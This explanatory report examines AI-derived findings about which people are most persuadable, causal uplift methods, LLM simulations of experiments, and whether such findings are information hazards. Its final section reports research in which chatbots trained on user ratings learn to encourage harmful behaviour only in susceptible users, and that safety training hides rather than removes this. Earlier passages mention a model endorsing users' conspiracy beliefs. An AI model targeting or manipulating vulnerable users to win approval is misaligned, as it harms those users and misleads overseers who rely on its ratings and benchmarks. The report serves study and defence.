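# AI-discovered findings about who is most persuadable, and whether to treat them as hazardous information

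## What a finding about persuadable people is, and how it could be hazardous

Some people change their minds more than others when someone tries to influence them. AI systems can now look for traits linked to this difference by searching interaction data, which are records of what people said, clicked or did while using an online system or an AI model. A finding about persuadable people is a claim, produced by such a search, that people with a given trait change their minds more than people without it. The same claim can help protect people from fraud or help a fraudster choose victims.

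In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 adults in Italy each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot. Participants who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion, and trust was the strongest predictor of these reports. A bank's fraud-prevention team could use this finding by asking customers how much they rely on chatbots and warning the most trusting ones early. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning gave some protection to randomly chosen participants who saw it before a language model tried to shift their views in conversation. A fraudster could use the finding about trust to target people who already trust AI systems.

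### Persuasion, manipulation and treatment effects

Persuasion is influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The paper acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

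*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two harms. In its account, manipulation always does "process harm", because it subverts a person's reasoning even when it fails. It does "outcome harm" only if the person's belief or behaviour changes to their detriment.

Persuadability (or susceptibility) is how much a person's belief or behaviour changes because of an attempt to influence it, whatever the means. Someone who drops a mistaken view on hearing good evidence is persuadable in this sense, and so is someone who sends money to a stranger after a flattering chat. A finding that certain people are persuadable therefore does not by itself show that they are vulnerable, and anyone judging the finding has to look at what the researchers were persuading people of, and how.

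The word "because" in that definition calls for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In the notation of Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Y(1) is a person's outcome if someone makes the attempt and Y(0) is the same person's outcome if nobody does. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the treatment effect on that person. Averaging it over everyone who shares the traits x gives the conditional treatment effect:

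τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E stands for the average, X for a person's traits, and the vertical bar for "among people with". The claim that trusting people are more persuadable means that τ is larger for people with high trust than for people with low trust.

Suppose a chatbot asks people to sign a petition. In the table below, 1 means that a person signs, and the last column gives the names marketers use for the four possible kinds of person, as listed in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024).

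| Person | Trust in AI | Y(1), if asked | Y(0), if not asked | Effect | Marketers' name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | low | 1 | 1 | 0 | sure thing |
| Dev | low | 0 | 1 | −1 | do-not-disturb |
| Ben | high | 0 | 0 | 0 | lost cause |
| Carla | high | 1 | 0 | +1 | persuadable |

The chatbot's average effect over all four people is zero, but when they are grouped by trust, the average is +0.5 for Ben and Carla and −0.5 for Anna and Dev. If the chatbot asks all four, its logs will contain one signature out of two in each group, and an analyst with only those logs will conclude that trust makes no difference.

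In real data, nobody sees both middle columns for the same person, which Künzel and colleagues call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Once the chatbot has asked her, Carla looks exactly like Anna, who would have signed anyway. The usual solution is to choose at random whom to approach and then compare groups. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did this across 16,088 conversations, with a chat about a non-political topic as the comparison, and found that frontier models shifted political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also had a comparison group. In that study, an AI assistant covertly argued one side of the debate over universal basic income, and the researchers registered in advance the subgroups they would examine, which makes it a very direct attempt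 to measure τ(x).

The Italian study is weaker on this point. Every participant talked to a chatbot and then rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion. That rating is the participant's guess at Y(1) − Y(0). Carrillo and colleagues interpret it more as a felt sense of influence than as a measure of stable belief change.

Even a sound estimate of τ(x), the average effect on people with traits x, can be wrong about an individual. Ben, for example, trusts AI but will never sign. Künzel and colleagues show that the best estimate of τ(x) is also the best guess, by mean squared error, at the effect on any one person with those traits. The remaining error comes from differences among people who look alike in the data, so a better estimation method cannot remove it.

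### Choosing whom to approach and choosing what to say

Microtargeting means using personal data to choose whom to approach (selection), what to say to a person already chosen (tailoring), or both.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský describe how companies practise selection. They estimate a campaign's effect on each customer, rank the customers from the largest effect to the smallest, and contact as many from the top as the budget allows. In the petition example, asking all four people gains nothing, since Carla's new signature cancels the loss of Dev's. Asking only the two who trust AI gains one signature, or half a signature per person reached. That half is the targeting gain, which is the extra effect per person reached that comes from using personal data. Tailoring would keep all four on the list and reword the petition in the hope of winning over Ben.

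Selection is often benign. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) applied the marketers' method, and their word "persuadables", to patients in a nationwide programme of home blood pressure monitoring. Across 7,278 matched pairs of patients, the programme raised the share with controlled blood pressure after six months by 5.2 percentage points. Among the 2,053 pairs whose blood pressure was uncontrolled at the start, the gain was 12.2 points. A health service short of monitors would have good reason to start with those patients.

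Most experiments on microtargeting, however, test tailoring, and their results conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK. Filling answers with facts made models more persuasive, but fitting answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

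Weak results from tailoring experiments don't show that a finding about who is persuadable is harmless. In these experiments, researchers vary the message but talk to everyone they have recruited, so every group includes people whom no message would persuade. The results leave open how much someone would gain by skipping those people. Evidence on that has to come from studies of selection, such as the two field experiments that Künzel and colleagues reanalysed, one on a mailing meant to raise voter turnout and one on doorstep conversations meant to reduce prejudice. In both, the effect differed between people, and Künzel and colleagues used their estimates to work out whom it would be better to treat.

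Simon objects that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. A fraudster who knows who would comply still has to reach them, which makes selection less valuable. But selection still helps, because it leaves fewer people to reach.

### The forms such knowledge takes

How dangerous a finding is depends a good deal on the form in which it gets out. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) suggests asking how much capacity for harm a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. It also notes that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for something a bad actor lacks. Both points also apply to findings about persuadability.

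A general statement, such as "people who trust AI change their minds more", is easy to copy and can't be taken back once it is public. But it is of limited use to a fraudster, who still has to find out which strangers trust AI and may well have guessed the pattern already.

A trained scoring model goes further than a general statement because it ranks individual people. In *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019), a model sorted an insurer's clients by the predicted effect of approaching them. The observed effect was a 5.94% rise in the response the company wanted in the top fifth, and a 6.02% fall in the bottom fifth. The model combined age, marital status, mortgages and other details in ways too complex to remember. It is also of little use without those details about each person, so its danger depends on who has them. Some models, however, can be reduced to simpler rules. The telemonitoring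 researchers used their models' most important features to write a scoring rule by hand that was simple enough for clinics to use directly, and a rule like that is as easy to share as a general statement.

A skilled user can take a published dataset and build a model that its publishers never released. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) put all 3,080 of the Italian conversations online, with each participant's trust and personality scores and reported changes of opinion. They removed personal identifiers, and they propose several uses for the data, including training algorithms to forecast persuasion outcomes. That suggestion is ordinary in a data paper, but such algorithms would be as useful to someone selecting targets as to a researcher designing warnings.

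Anyone who has a list of persuadable people's names and a way to contact them can target them without statistics or further data. The list becomes outdated as people change, and its owner can delete it if nobody has copied it, but a leak immediately exposes the people named on it.

In the last form, learned targeting, a deployed system may come to treat susceptible people differently because its training rewarded it for doing so. Nobody has written down a finding, so an editor has nothing to withhold, and the only remedy is for the system's operator to look for the behaviour and change it.

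Leaving learned targeting aside, the danger per user rises roughly with how much work a form of the finding saves. But forms that save more work tend to have fewer users. Anyone can read a published sentence, while a list may never leave one company.

### Information hazards and dual-use research

The standard term for this kind of risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The types it describes include idea hazards, where a general idea can be enough to set a capable person to work; data hazards, where specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can create a risk directly; and attention hazards, where drawing attention to an especially potent possibility can raise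 the risk even when the facts are already public. The general statement about trust falls under idea hazards, and the dataset and the list fall under data hazards. All three can also be attention hazards, because a public dispute over whether to suppress a finding advertises it.

The definition covers only true information, a condition that is hard for findings about persuadable people to meet. The evidence on trust is not settled. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a short training in which people play the part of a language model made them less susceptible to AI persuasion, but their trust in AI did not predict how far the AI persuaded them (a coefficient of 0.04, p = 0.62). The evidence on need for cognition, the taste for effortful thinking, is mixed. Carrillo and colleagues associate more of it with larger reported changes of opinion, while *Do People Trust AI Assistants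 Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people with less of it tended to be easier to persuade. The two studies measured different outcomes, so they could both be right, but a fraudster who relied on the wrong one would choose targets no better than chance, or worse. Keeping a false finding secret does not protect anyone from being selected as a target. Publishing it can still cause other harm, for instance if a bank guards the wrong customers.

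The definition also sets no threshold for harm. Bostrom lists ways knowledge can cause harm and deliberately doesn't weigh them against the benefits. Almost any useful fact about human weakness would qualify as an information hazard, so the label is only a reason to examine a finding.

Dual-use research of concern is a narrower, official category. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, quotes the US government's definition of it as life sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A finding about chatbot users who trust easily falls outside this category, if only because it isn't life sciences research.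 The amount of modification needed is still a useful test, because someone could misuse a list of names as it is but would have to adapt a general statement a great deal first.

A researcher, reviewer, editor or release committee with such a finding has six questions to answer. They are in this order because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. How did the finding come about? Did researchers compare people they had approached with people they had not, or has a deployed system picked up the pattern without anyone stating it?
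2. Is the difference between people real?
3. How much would it add to what a targeter could achieve without it?
4. Who would use it, for harm and for protection, and do they have the data they would need?
5. Which rules on research and on targeting apply?
6. What should the holder publish, in which form, and who should get the rest? One option is structured access, in which approved people use the data or the model under conditions and never receive a copy.

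## How AI is used to find out who is persuadable

To search for persuadable people, a researcher usually collects interactions, assigns traits to the people in them, and measures how much each person changed. The researcher then fits a model that predicts the change from the traits, ranks the traits by how much they improve the prediction, and reports the top-ranked traits as a finding. Social scientists worked this way before AI, but they usually had to name a trait before testing it. With machine learning, a researcher can supply dozens of traits and let an algorithm pick out the ones that best predict the change.

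The interactions can come from volunteers in a study, people simulated by a language model, or users of a commercial chatbot. The source determines what the searcher can know about each person and whether anyone measured real change.

### Searching the conversations of volunteers

Talk2AI, the Italian project behind the finding about trust in AI, went through all six steps. In spring 2025, Carrillo and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 69 through a survey panel and randomly assigned each to one of four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 or a Mistral model (Mistral 8b according to the results paper, Mistral Large according to the data paper). Each person discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, keeping the same topic and model for all four weeks. Each conversation had ten messages from the participant and ten replies. Of the 2,644 people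 who registered, 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks, giving 3,080 conversations, so the results describe people who were willing to come back to a chatbot three times.

The models were not trying especially hard to persuade. According to the data paper by Carrillo and colleagues, the platform added hidden instructions to the participants' messages. In the first turn, these told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments. In later turns, they told it to reply in about 100 words and not let the participant change the subject. Participants had to open with at least 50 words on their own view, and the interface offered them ready-made ways to challenge the model. The models therefore tried to influence people largely by criticizing their reasoning, and those who reported a change may simply be people who take criticism well. Someone who resists a chatbot's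 objections about climate change might still be persuaded by flattery.

To record participants' traits, the researchers asked about age, education, work, household size and trouble paying bills. Before every conversation, participants also answered 24 questions about their trust in language models, their need for cognition and the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Software extracted more features from the text, such as its emotional tone and the number of fallacies on each side. The search began with 58 features in all.

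After each conversation, participants used sliders to rate how strongly they still held their initial arguments (conviction), how much the conversation had changed their views (opinion change) and how human the model had seemed. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

#### Random forests

Carrillo and colleagues fitted a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might first separate people with high trust in AI from the rest, then split the high-trust group by agreeableness. For each final group, the tree predicts the average score of the people in it.

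A single tree easily picks up chance patterns in the data. If three agreeable plumbers happened to report large changes, a deep enough tree would have a branch for agreeable plumbers. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each on a different random sample of the data, and averaging their predictions. Chance patterns differ from tree to tree and tend to cancel out, while a pattern that runs through the data shows up in most trees.

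Forests suit this kind of search because they can find thresholds and combinations that nobody specified in advance. For example, trust might matter only above a certain level, or only among extraverts. But a forest can contain hundreds of trees, too many to interpret directly, so the researchers need another method to work out which traits its predictions depend on.

#### SHAP values

That method was SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the traits, and the payoff is the gap between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

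Suppose that the average predicted opinion change is 40 points and that the model predicts 60 for Carla, who is trusting and agreeable. With only her trust score, the prediction would be 52. With only her agreeableness score, it would be 44. Trust adds 12 points if it comes first (from 40 to 52) and 16 points if it comes second (from 44 to 60). Its SHAP value is the average of the two:

φ(trust) = ½ [(52 − 40) + (60 − 44)] = 14

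The same calculation gives agreeableness a value of 6, and the two values add up to the 20-point difference between Carla and the average. With more traits, the calculation averages over every possible order of the traits. To rank the traits, researchers average the size of each trait's SHAP value, ignoring its sign, over everyone in the data.

Carrillo and colleagues also used this ranking to shorten the list of features. They fitted a forest, dropped the feature with the lowest average, and fitted again. In most rounds they also put one discarded feature back, in case it worked better in the smaller set. Their final list combined the five sets of features that predicted best.

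SHAP values describe how a model arrives at its predictions, and they can't show why people change their minds. If trusting people also tend to be polite, and polite people tell researchers that a conversation was influential, trust will have a high SHAP value even if trusting people aren't any more persuadable as a result of their trust.

#### What the search found

The usual measure of how well such a model predicts is R², the share of the variation in people's scores that the predictions account for:

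R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

A model that predicts the average for everyone has an R² of 0, and a perfect model has an R² of 1. Carrillo and colleagues calculated the forest's R² by cross-validation: they fitted the model on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing. They also fitted a linear mixed model to check the forest's results.

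| What participants rated | Random forest, R² | Forest's typical error, in points out of 100 | Mixed model, fixed effects only, R² | Mixed model with individual differences, R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion change | 0.34 | 25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Conviction | 0.26 | 19 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| How human the model seemed | 0.44 | 23 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Money kept from the charity | 0.24 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

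An R² of 0.34 is respectable for a psychological study, but it is not much help in picking out individuals. The forest's predictions of opinion change were typically wrong by 25 points, and the figures imply that guessing the average for every participant would typically be wrong by about 31.

The forest model also predicted participants' feeling of having changed their minds better than it predicted their conviction, although conviction is closer to what a persuader wants to shift. Conviction barely moved in any case. Participants tended to stay near their starting positions from week to week, and strong convictions rarely weakened.

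The mixed model separates what the measured features explain from what is simply particular to each person. It has this form:

Y_it = β₀ + β_t·t + X_i·β + Z_it·γ + t·Z_it·δ + u_i + ε_it

Y_it is person i's rating in week t. X_i contains fixed characteristics and scores, such as education and trust in AI. Z_it contains personality scores and features of that week's conversation, and the term t·Z_it·δ allows their influence to grow or fade over time. These are the fixed effects. The term u_i is a personal baseline, how much higher or lower one participant's ratings are every week than the fixed effects would predict, and ε_it is the remainder.

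For opinion change, the fixed effects explain 17% of the variation, and adding the personal baselines raises this to 55%. So more than a third of the variation comes from steady differences between people that none of the measured features captures. Part of this may only be a habit of pushing sliders to the right. But if some of it is real, a company whose users return every day could use it more easily than a stranger could, because estimating a person's baseline takes several conversations with them, and the company already has those.

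The forest's R² of 0.34 is twice the mixed model's 0.17. This may be because forests can find curved relationships and interactions between variables that a linear model misses. The forest may also have scored higher because it was trained on a participant's conversations from some weeks and tested on the same person's conversations from others, unless all four were always kept in the same fifth of the data.

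The search linked larger reported changes to trust, need for cognition, agreeableness and extraversion, with trust ranked first for opinion change. Trust was also a strong predictor in the mixed models. The features predicted opinion change less well in conversations about climate change, where the fixed effects explained 18% of the variation, than in conversations about health or maths, where they explained about 25%.

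In the last step, stating the finding, the claim became stronger than the analysis supports. The paper's title says that language models can persuade "only psychologically susceptible humans". The analysis found that ratings of change rise gradually with certain traits, but it did not identify a group of people whom the models could not persuade. A reviewer should compare the sentence that people will repeat, usually the title or a line from the abstract, with the ranking it is based on.

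### Simulating an experiment with a language model

Recruiting 770 people for four weeks is slow and expensive. A language model can produce thousands of simulated participants in an afternoon. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) is the largest test of whether simulated answers resemble those of real people. It draws on 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects.

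For each experiment, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that real participants had read and the survey question, and asked it to estimate that person's answer. They repeated this for a representative range of people under each condition, then calculated the predicted treatment effect as the difference between the average answers in two conditions. A simulation can also estimate the same invented person's answer both with the treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), whereas an experiment can't observe both for a real person.

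The effects GPT-4 predicted correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results it had seen. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models may well do better.

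However, GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real effects, according to a commentary on the paper by Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology. Such estimates can still be used to choose between messages. If the model predicts that one message will shift opinion by 10 points and another by 6, and the true figures are 5 and 3, it has still picked the better message. But anyone who used the predictions to calculate the gain from targeting would get about twice the real figure.

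#### The authors' misuse test

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether the same method could help someone do harm, by checking whether GPT-4 could identify which social media posts were likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley concludes that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages yet still help someone find the most damaging existing ones. A filter that detects harmful writing would miss this, because the user asks only for a prediction. An honest public health researcher might ask for the same prediction when deciding which false claims to rebut first.

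This test was about choosing messages. To choose which people to target, a user would have to compare predicted effects across different kinds of people, which is harder to simulate accurately.

#### Whether simulations can find persuadable groups

On differences between groups, Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. It would be easy to take this to mean that the model can predict which groups are more persuadable. But a model can rank messages correctly within every group and still be wrong about which group moves more, as in this invented example:

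| Message | Real effect, younger people | Simulated effect, younger people | Real effect, older people | Simulated effect, older people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The simulation correctly ranks message A above message B in both groups. But it makes older people look more persuadable than younger people, when they are actually half as persuadable. Someone who used it to decide which group to protect would pick the wrong one.

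Other studies give reason to expect this kind of error. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an average difference between conditions, while an interaction means that the size of one effect depends on something else. A difference in persuadability is an interaction between an influence attempt and a trait. Many interactions in psychology involve two features of the experiment and no personal trait, so the 47% is only a rough guide for persuadability.

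*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* tests whether simulated people can reproduce the pattern of who believes and shares misinformation. The researchers gave language models profiles of real survey respondents, covering their social networks, demographics, attitudes and behaviour, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. The models' main biases were that they overstated the role of attitudes and ignored people's networks. Anyone using these simulated people to find out who is susceptible would therefore tend to put too much weight on attitudes and miss the influence of friends and contacts.

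#### Training a model on individual answers

Developers can improve a simulation by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a fine-tuning dataset, SocSci210, from 2.9 million answers given by 400,491 participants in 210 US experiments. Each answer comes with the participant's demographic profile and experimental condition. The researchers trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

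On the unseen experiments, the best model's simulated answers matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before. But its accuracy at predicting individuals' answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing scores 61.2. A different training method, which showed the model contrasting pairs of answers, raised individual accuracy only to 74.0, which still leaves an average error of about a quarter of the answer scale.

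A model can get better at describing a group while getting worse at predicting its members. Suppose people with the same profile answer 2, 4 and 6 in equal numbers on a seven-point scale. A model that always predicts 4 is wrong by 1.3 points on average. A model that guesses 2, 4 and 6 equally often matches the group's distribution of answers exactly, but its guesses for individuals are wrong by 1.8 points on average.

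Kolluri and colleagues score how well a model predicts a person's answer under a given condition. A model could do well on this measure without identifying who is persuadable, so it might not distinguish Carla from Anna in the petition example.

Fine-tuning helped most when the training data included part of the same research. After training on three-quarters of the conditions in a set of studies, a smaller model matched the spread of answers in the remaining conditions 71% better than before. This favours organisations that keep running experiments on the same subject, such as a campaign that has tested twenty messages and wants to predict the effect of the next one.

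Richer profiles may help somewhat. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026), 1,511 people in Serbia filled in a survey and reacted to 56 social media posts. The researchers turned the survey answers into descriptions of each person's demographics, attitudes or both, and used 27 language models to predict the same reactions. The models achieved "modest but genuine" prediction. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study which found that digital twins, which are AI models of particular people, do not yet replicate those people's views.

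A finding about who is persuadable that comes from a simulation is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on real people. Simulations cost so little to run that a fraudster might act on the finding anyway, but the evidence so far gives little reason to think it would help them pick victims who are easier to persuade.

### Analysing the chats of a company's users

AI companies can study their users' conversations instead of recruiting or simulating people. Users produce millions of conversations a day, many of them about money, health and relationships. The best-documented analysis of such records is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* dates to a single week in December 2025.

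The researchers were looking for disempowerment, a broader category than persuasion. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. The researchers could rarely see what users did afterward, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. A conversation would count, for example, if Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against them, or wrote a series of romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

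They also rated each conversation for four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, which they call amplifying factors:

- authority projection, where the user treats Claude as a master or guru and asks permission for ordinary decisions
- attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, where a user says, for instance, that they can't get through the day without it
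- vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a major disruption in the user's life

Vulnerability was the most common amplifying factor. About one interaction in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, or roughly 5,000 in the sample. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe harms, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The researchers found potential disempowerment, and signs that it had happened, more often when an amplifying factor was more strongly present. The risk was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, healthcare and wellness. According to Anthropic's post, the users involved usually sought Claude's guidance actively and repeatedly.

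Authority projection resembles an extreme form of the trust in AI that ranked first in Talk2AI, so two very different methods produced similar findings. Talk2AI looked mainly for lasting characteristics, whereas vulnerability can come from a circumstance that may pass within months, such as a crisis or a bereavement. A list of people in crisis would go out of date faster than a list of agreeable people, but it would probably be more dangerous while it was current.

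The method has limits as a way to find persuadable people. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group. For privacy reasons, they also looked at each conversation on its own, so they could not compare a user's views before and after it. The ratings of vulnerability and potential harm come from the same transcript, so a user writing in great distress might push both up even if distress made nobody easier to influence.

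The researchers did find some users who said they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, or who acted on conspiracy theories it had endorsed. These cases are better evidence that someone was influenced, though they can't show how much more common this is among vulnerable users. User ratings would not reveal the problem either. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

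Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that protects privacy by giving researchers summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the raw text. They published a general finding with some rates, which nobody could use to find a particular person. But without the privacy protections, the company that holds the chats could use much the same ratings to produce a list of accounts. It might not need personality questionnaires either, since *The AI interviewer* describes work by Peters and colleagues in which language models inferred people's Big Five traits from free-form chats.

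### How much of the work is automated

Software already performs most of the work in all these searches, but people still make the choices that determine what a search can find.

| Step | Talk2AI | SocSci210 | Anthropic's chat analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect interactions | Researchers recruited volunteers; a web platform ran the chats | Earlier researchers ran the experiments | Users talked to Claude for their own reasons |
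| Attach traits | Questionnaires, plus software for emotions and fallacies | An AI agent extracted demographic profiles from the original files | Software rated each conversation |
| Measure change | Participants rated themselves | No measure of individual change, only answers under each condition | Software rated the potential for harm |
| Fit and rank | Random forests and SHAP | Fine-tuning, with no ranking of traits | Software grouped conversations and counted patterns |
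| State the finding | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

Studies from different fields store their data in different ways. Kolluri and colleagues saved a lot of work by using the AI agent in the SocSci210 column to convert 210 studies into one common format. Somebody looking for persuadable people could use a similar agent to pool old experiments whose researchers never checked whether some people were easier to persuade than others.

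Agents can also do the analysis. 科技日报's *AI之于社会科学，是侵蚀还是重塑？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a commentary in Nature, reports that the political scientist David Lazer used AI to produce a 28-page paper from survey data in an hour, with a literature review, charts and tables. The article also warns that agents can build and test dozens of versions of an analysis within minutes, then work backwards to a hypothesis that fits the best result. With 58 features and four outcomes, as in Talk2AI, a careless or dishonest user of such an agent would almost certainly get some kind of finding. A researcher could also use that speed to run every reasonable version of the analysis and report how many agree.

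In *Automated social science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton also automate hypothesis generation. Their system proposes causal relationships, builds simulated people with a language model, designs an experiment on them and analyses the results. They tested it on a negotiation, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction. A system like this could run an entire search for persuadable people without involving any real people, but its findings would have all the problems of simulated participants.

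Collecting answers from real people is still the slow part, and AI is making it less reliable. According to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development estimate that up to 45% of responses to the kind of survey they study reproduce AI output. A search for persuadable people in such responses might pick up patterns in how chatbots answer instead of how people do.

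People also choose which outcome to measure, and that choice can change the finding. In Talk2AI, age was an important predictor of conviction but not of opinion change. A team that had measured only conviction might have published a finding about older people without learning that age was not an important predictor of opinion change.

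## How systems learn whom to influence without anyone stating a finding

Each search described so far ended with a person writing down a result. A system can learn whom to target without that step. It needs only a reward, such as clicks, purchases or approval, that susceptible people give more readily than others. The pattern of who is susceptible is then stored only in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in the records of an advert delivery system.

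### How a reward leads to targeting

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, from 1 to 10. A user who wants to stop gambling writes that tonight feels lucky. The chatbot can advise against playing or encourage it, and these invented ratings follow:

| | Rating for careful advice | Rating for encouragement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most users | 8 | 2 |
| Susceptible users | 5 | 9 |

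If nothing in the conversations tells the two groups apart, the chatbot has to treat them alike. With a share p of susceptible users, encouragement earns more on average only if

9p + 2(1 − p) > 5p + 8(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 0.6. As long as susceptible users are a minority, training favours careful advice for everyone.

Now suppose that susceptible users tend to mention something that other users don't, or that the chatbot is given a stored profile of each user. During training, the chatbot produces varied answers, and the training method makes the highly rated ones more likely in similar contexts. Encouragement gets high ratings from susceptible users and low ratings from others, so the chatbot's behaviour comes to depend on the information that distinguishes them. This raises the average rating however rare susceptible users are. If they make up 2% of users, the average rises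 from 7.94 to 8.02, which a company could easily miss or mistake for a small improvement.

The system learns an approximation of who is persuadable. If a shop's system is rewarded for every purchase, it gets the same reward for a sale to Anna, who would have bought anyway, as for a sale to Carla, who would not have bought without its influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that telling such cases apart is much harder than ordinary advertising attribution. A chatbot's training comes closer to measuring persuadability, because it compares the ratings that similar users give to different answers. But those ratings still measure approval, and people can approve of an answer that has no effect on what they believe or do.

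### The demonstration with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had it act as a chatbot therapist. Users described a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger, and often strongly wanted to carry on.

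Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simulated users' messages and short backgrounds giving each user's age, job, history and character. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied independence. A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

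In each round of training, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They used the updated model to collect conversations for the next round. When every user was gameable, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds.

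Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank.

A background describing someone as gullible could make gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also ran a test in which the users differed only in their favourite colour. Half were gameable and liked red, and the rest liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

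The colour result suggests that removing sensitive traits from the data may not prevent learned targeting. A system can learn to target people by any trait that correlates with the reward, including one that no psychologist would think to test.

#### Mitigations

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety-training examples into each round. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy chats fell only slightly. The models did score better on safety benchmarks, so a company relying on those scores could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

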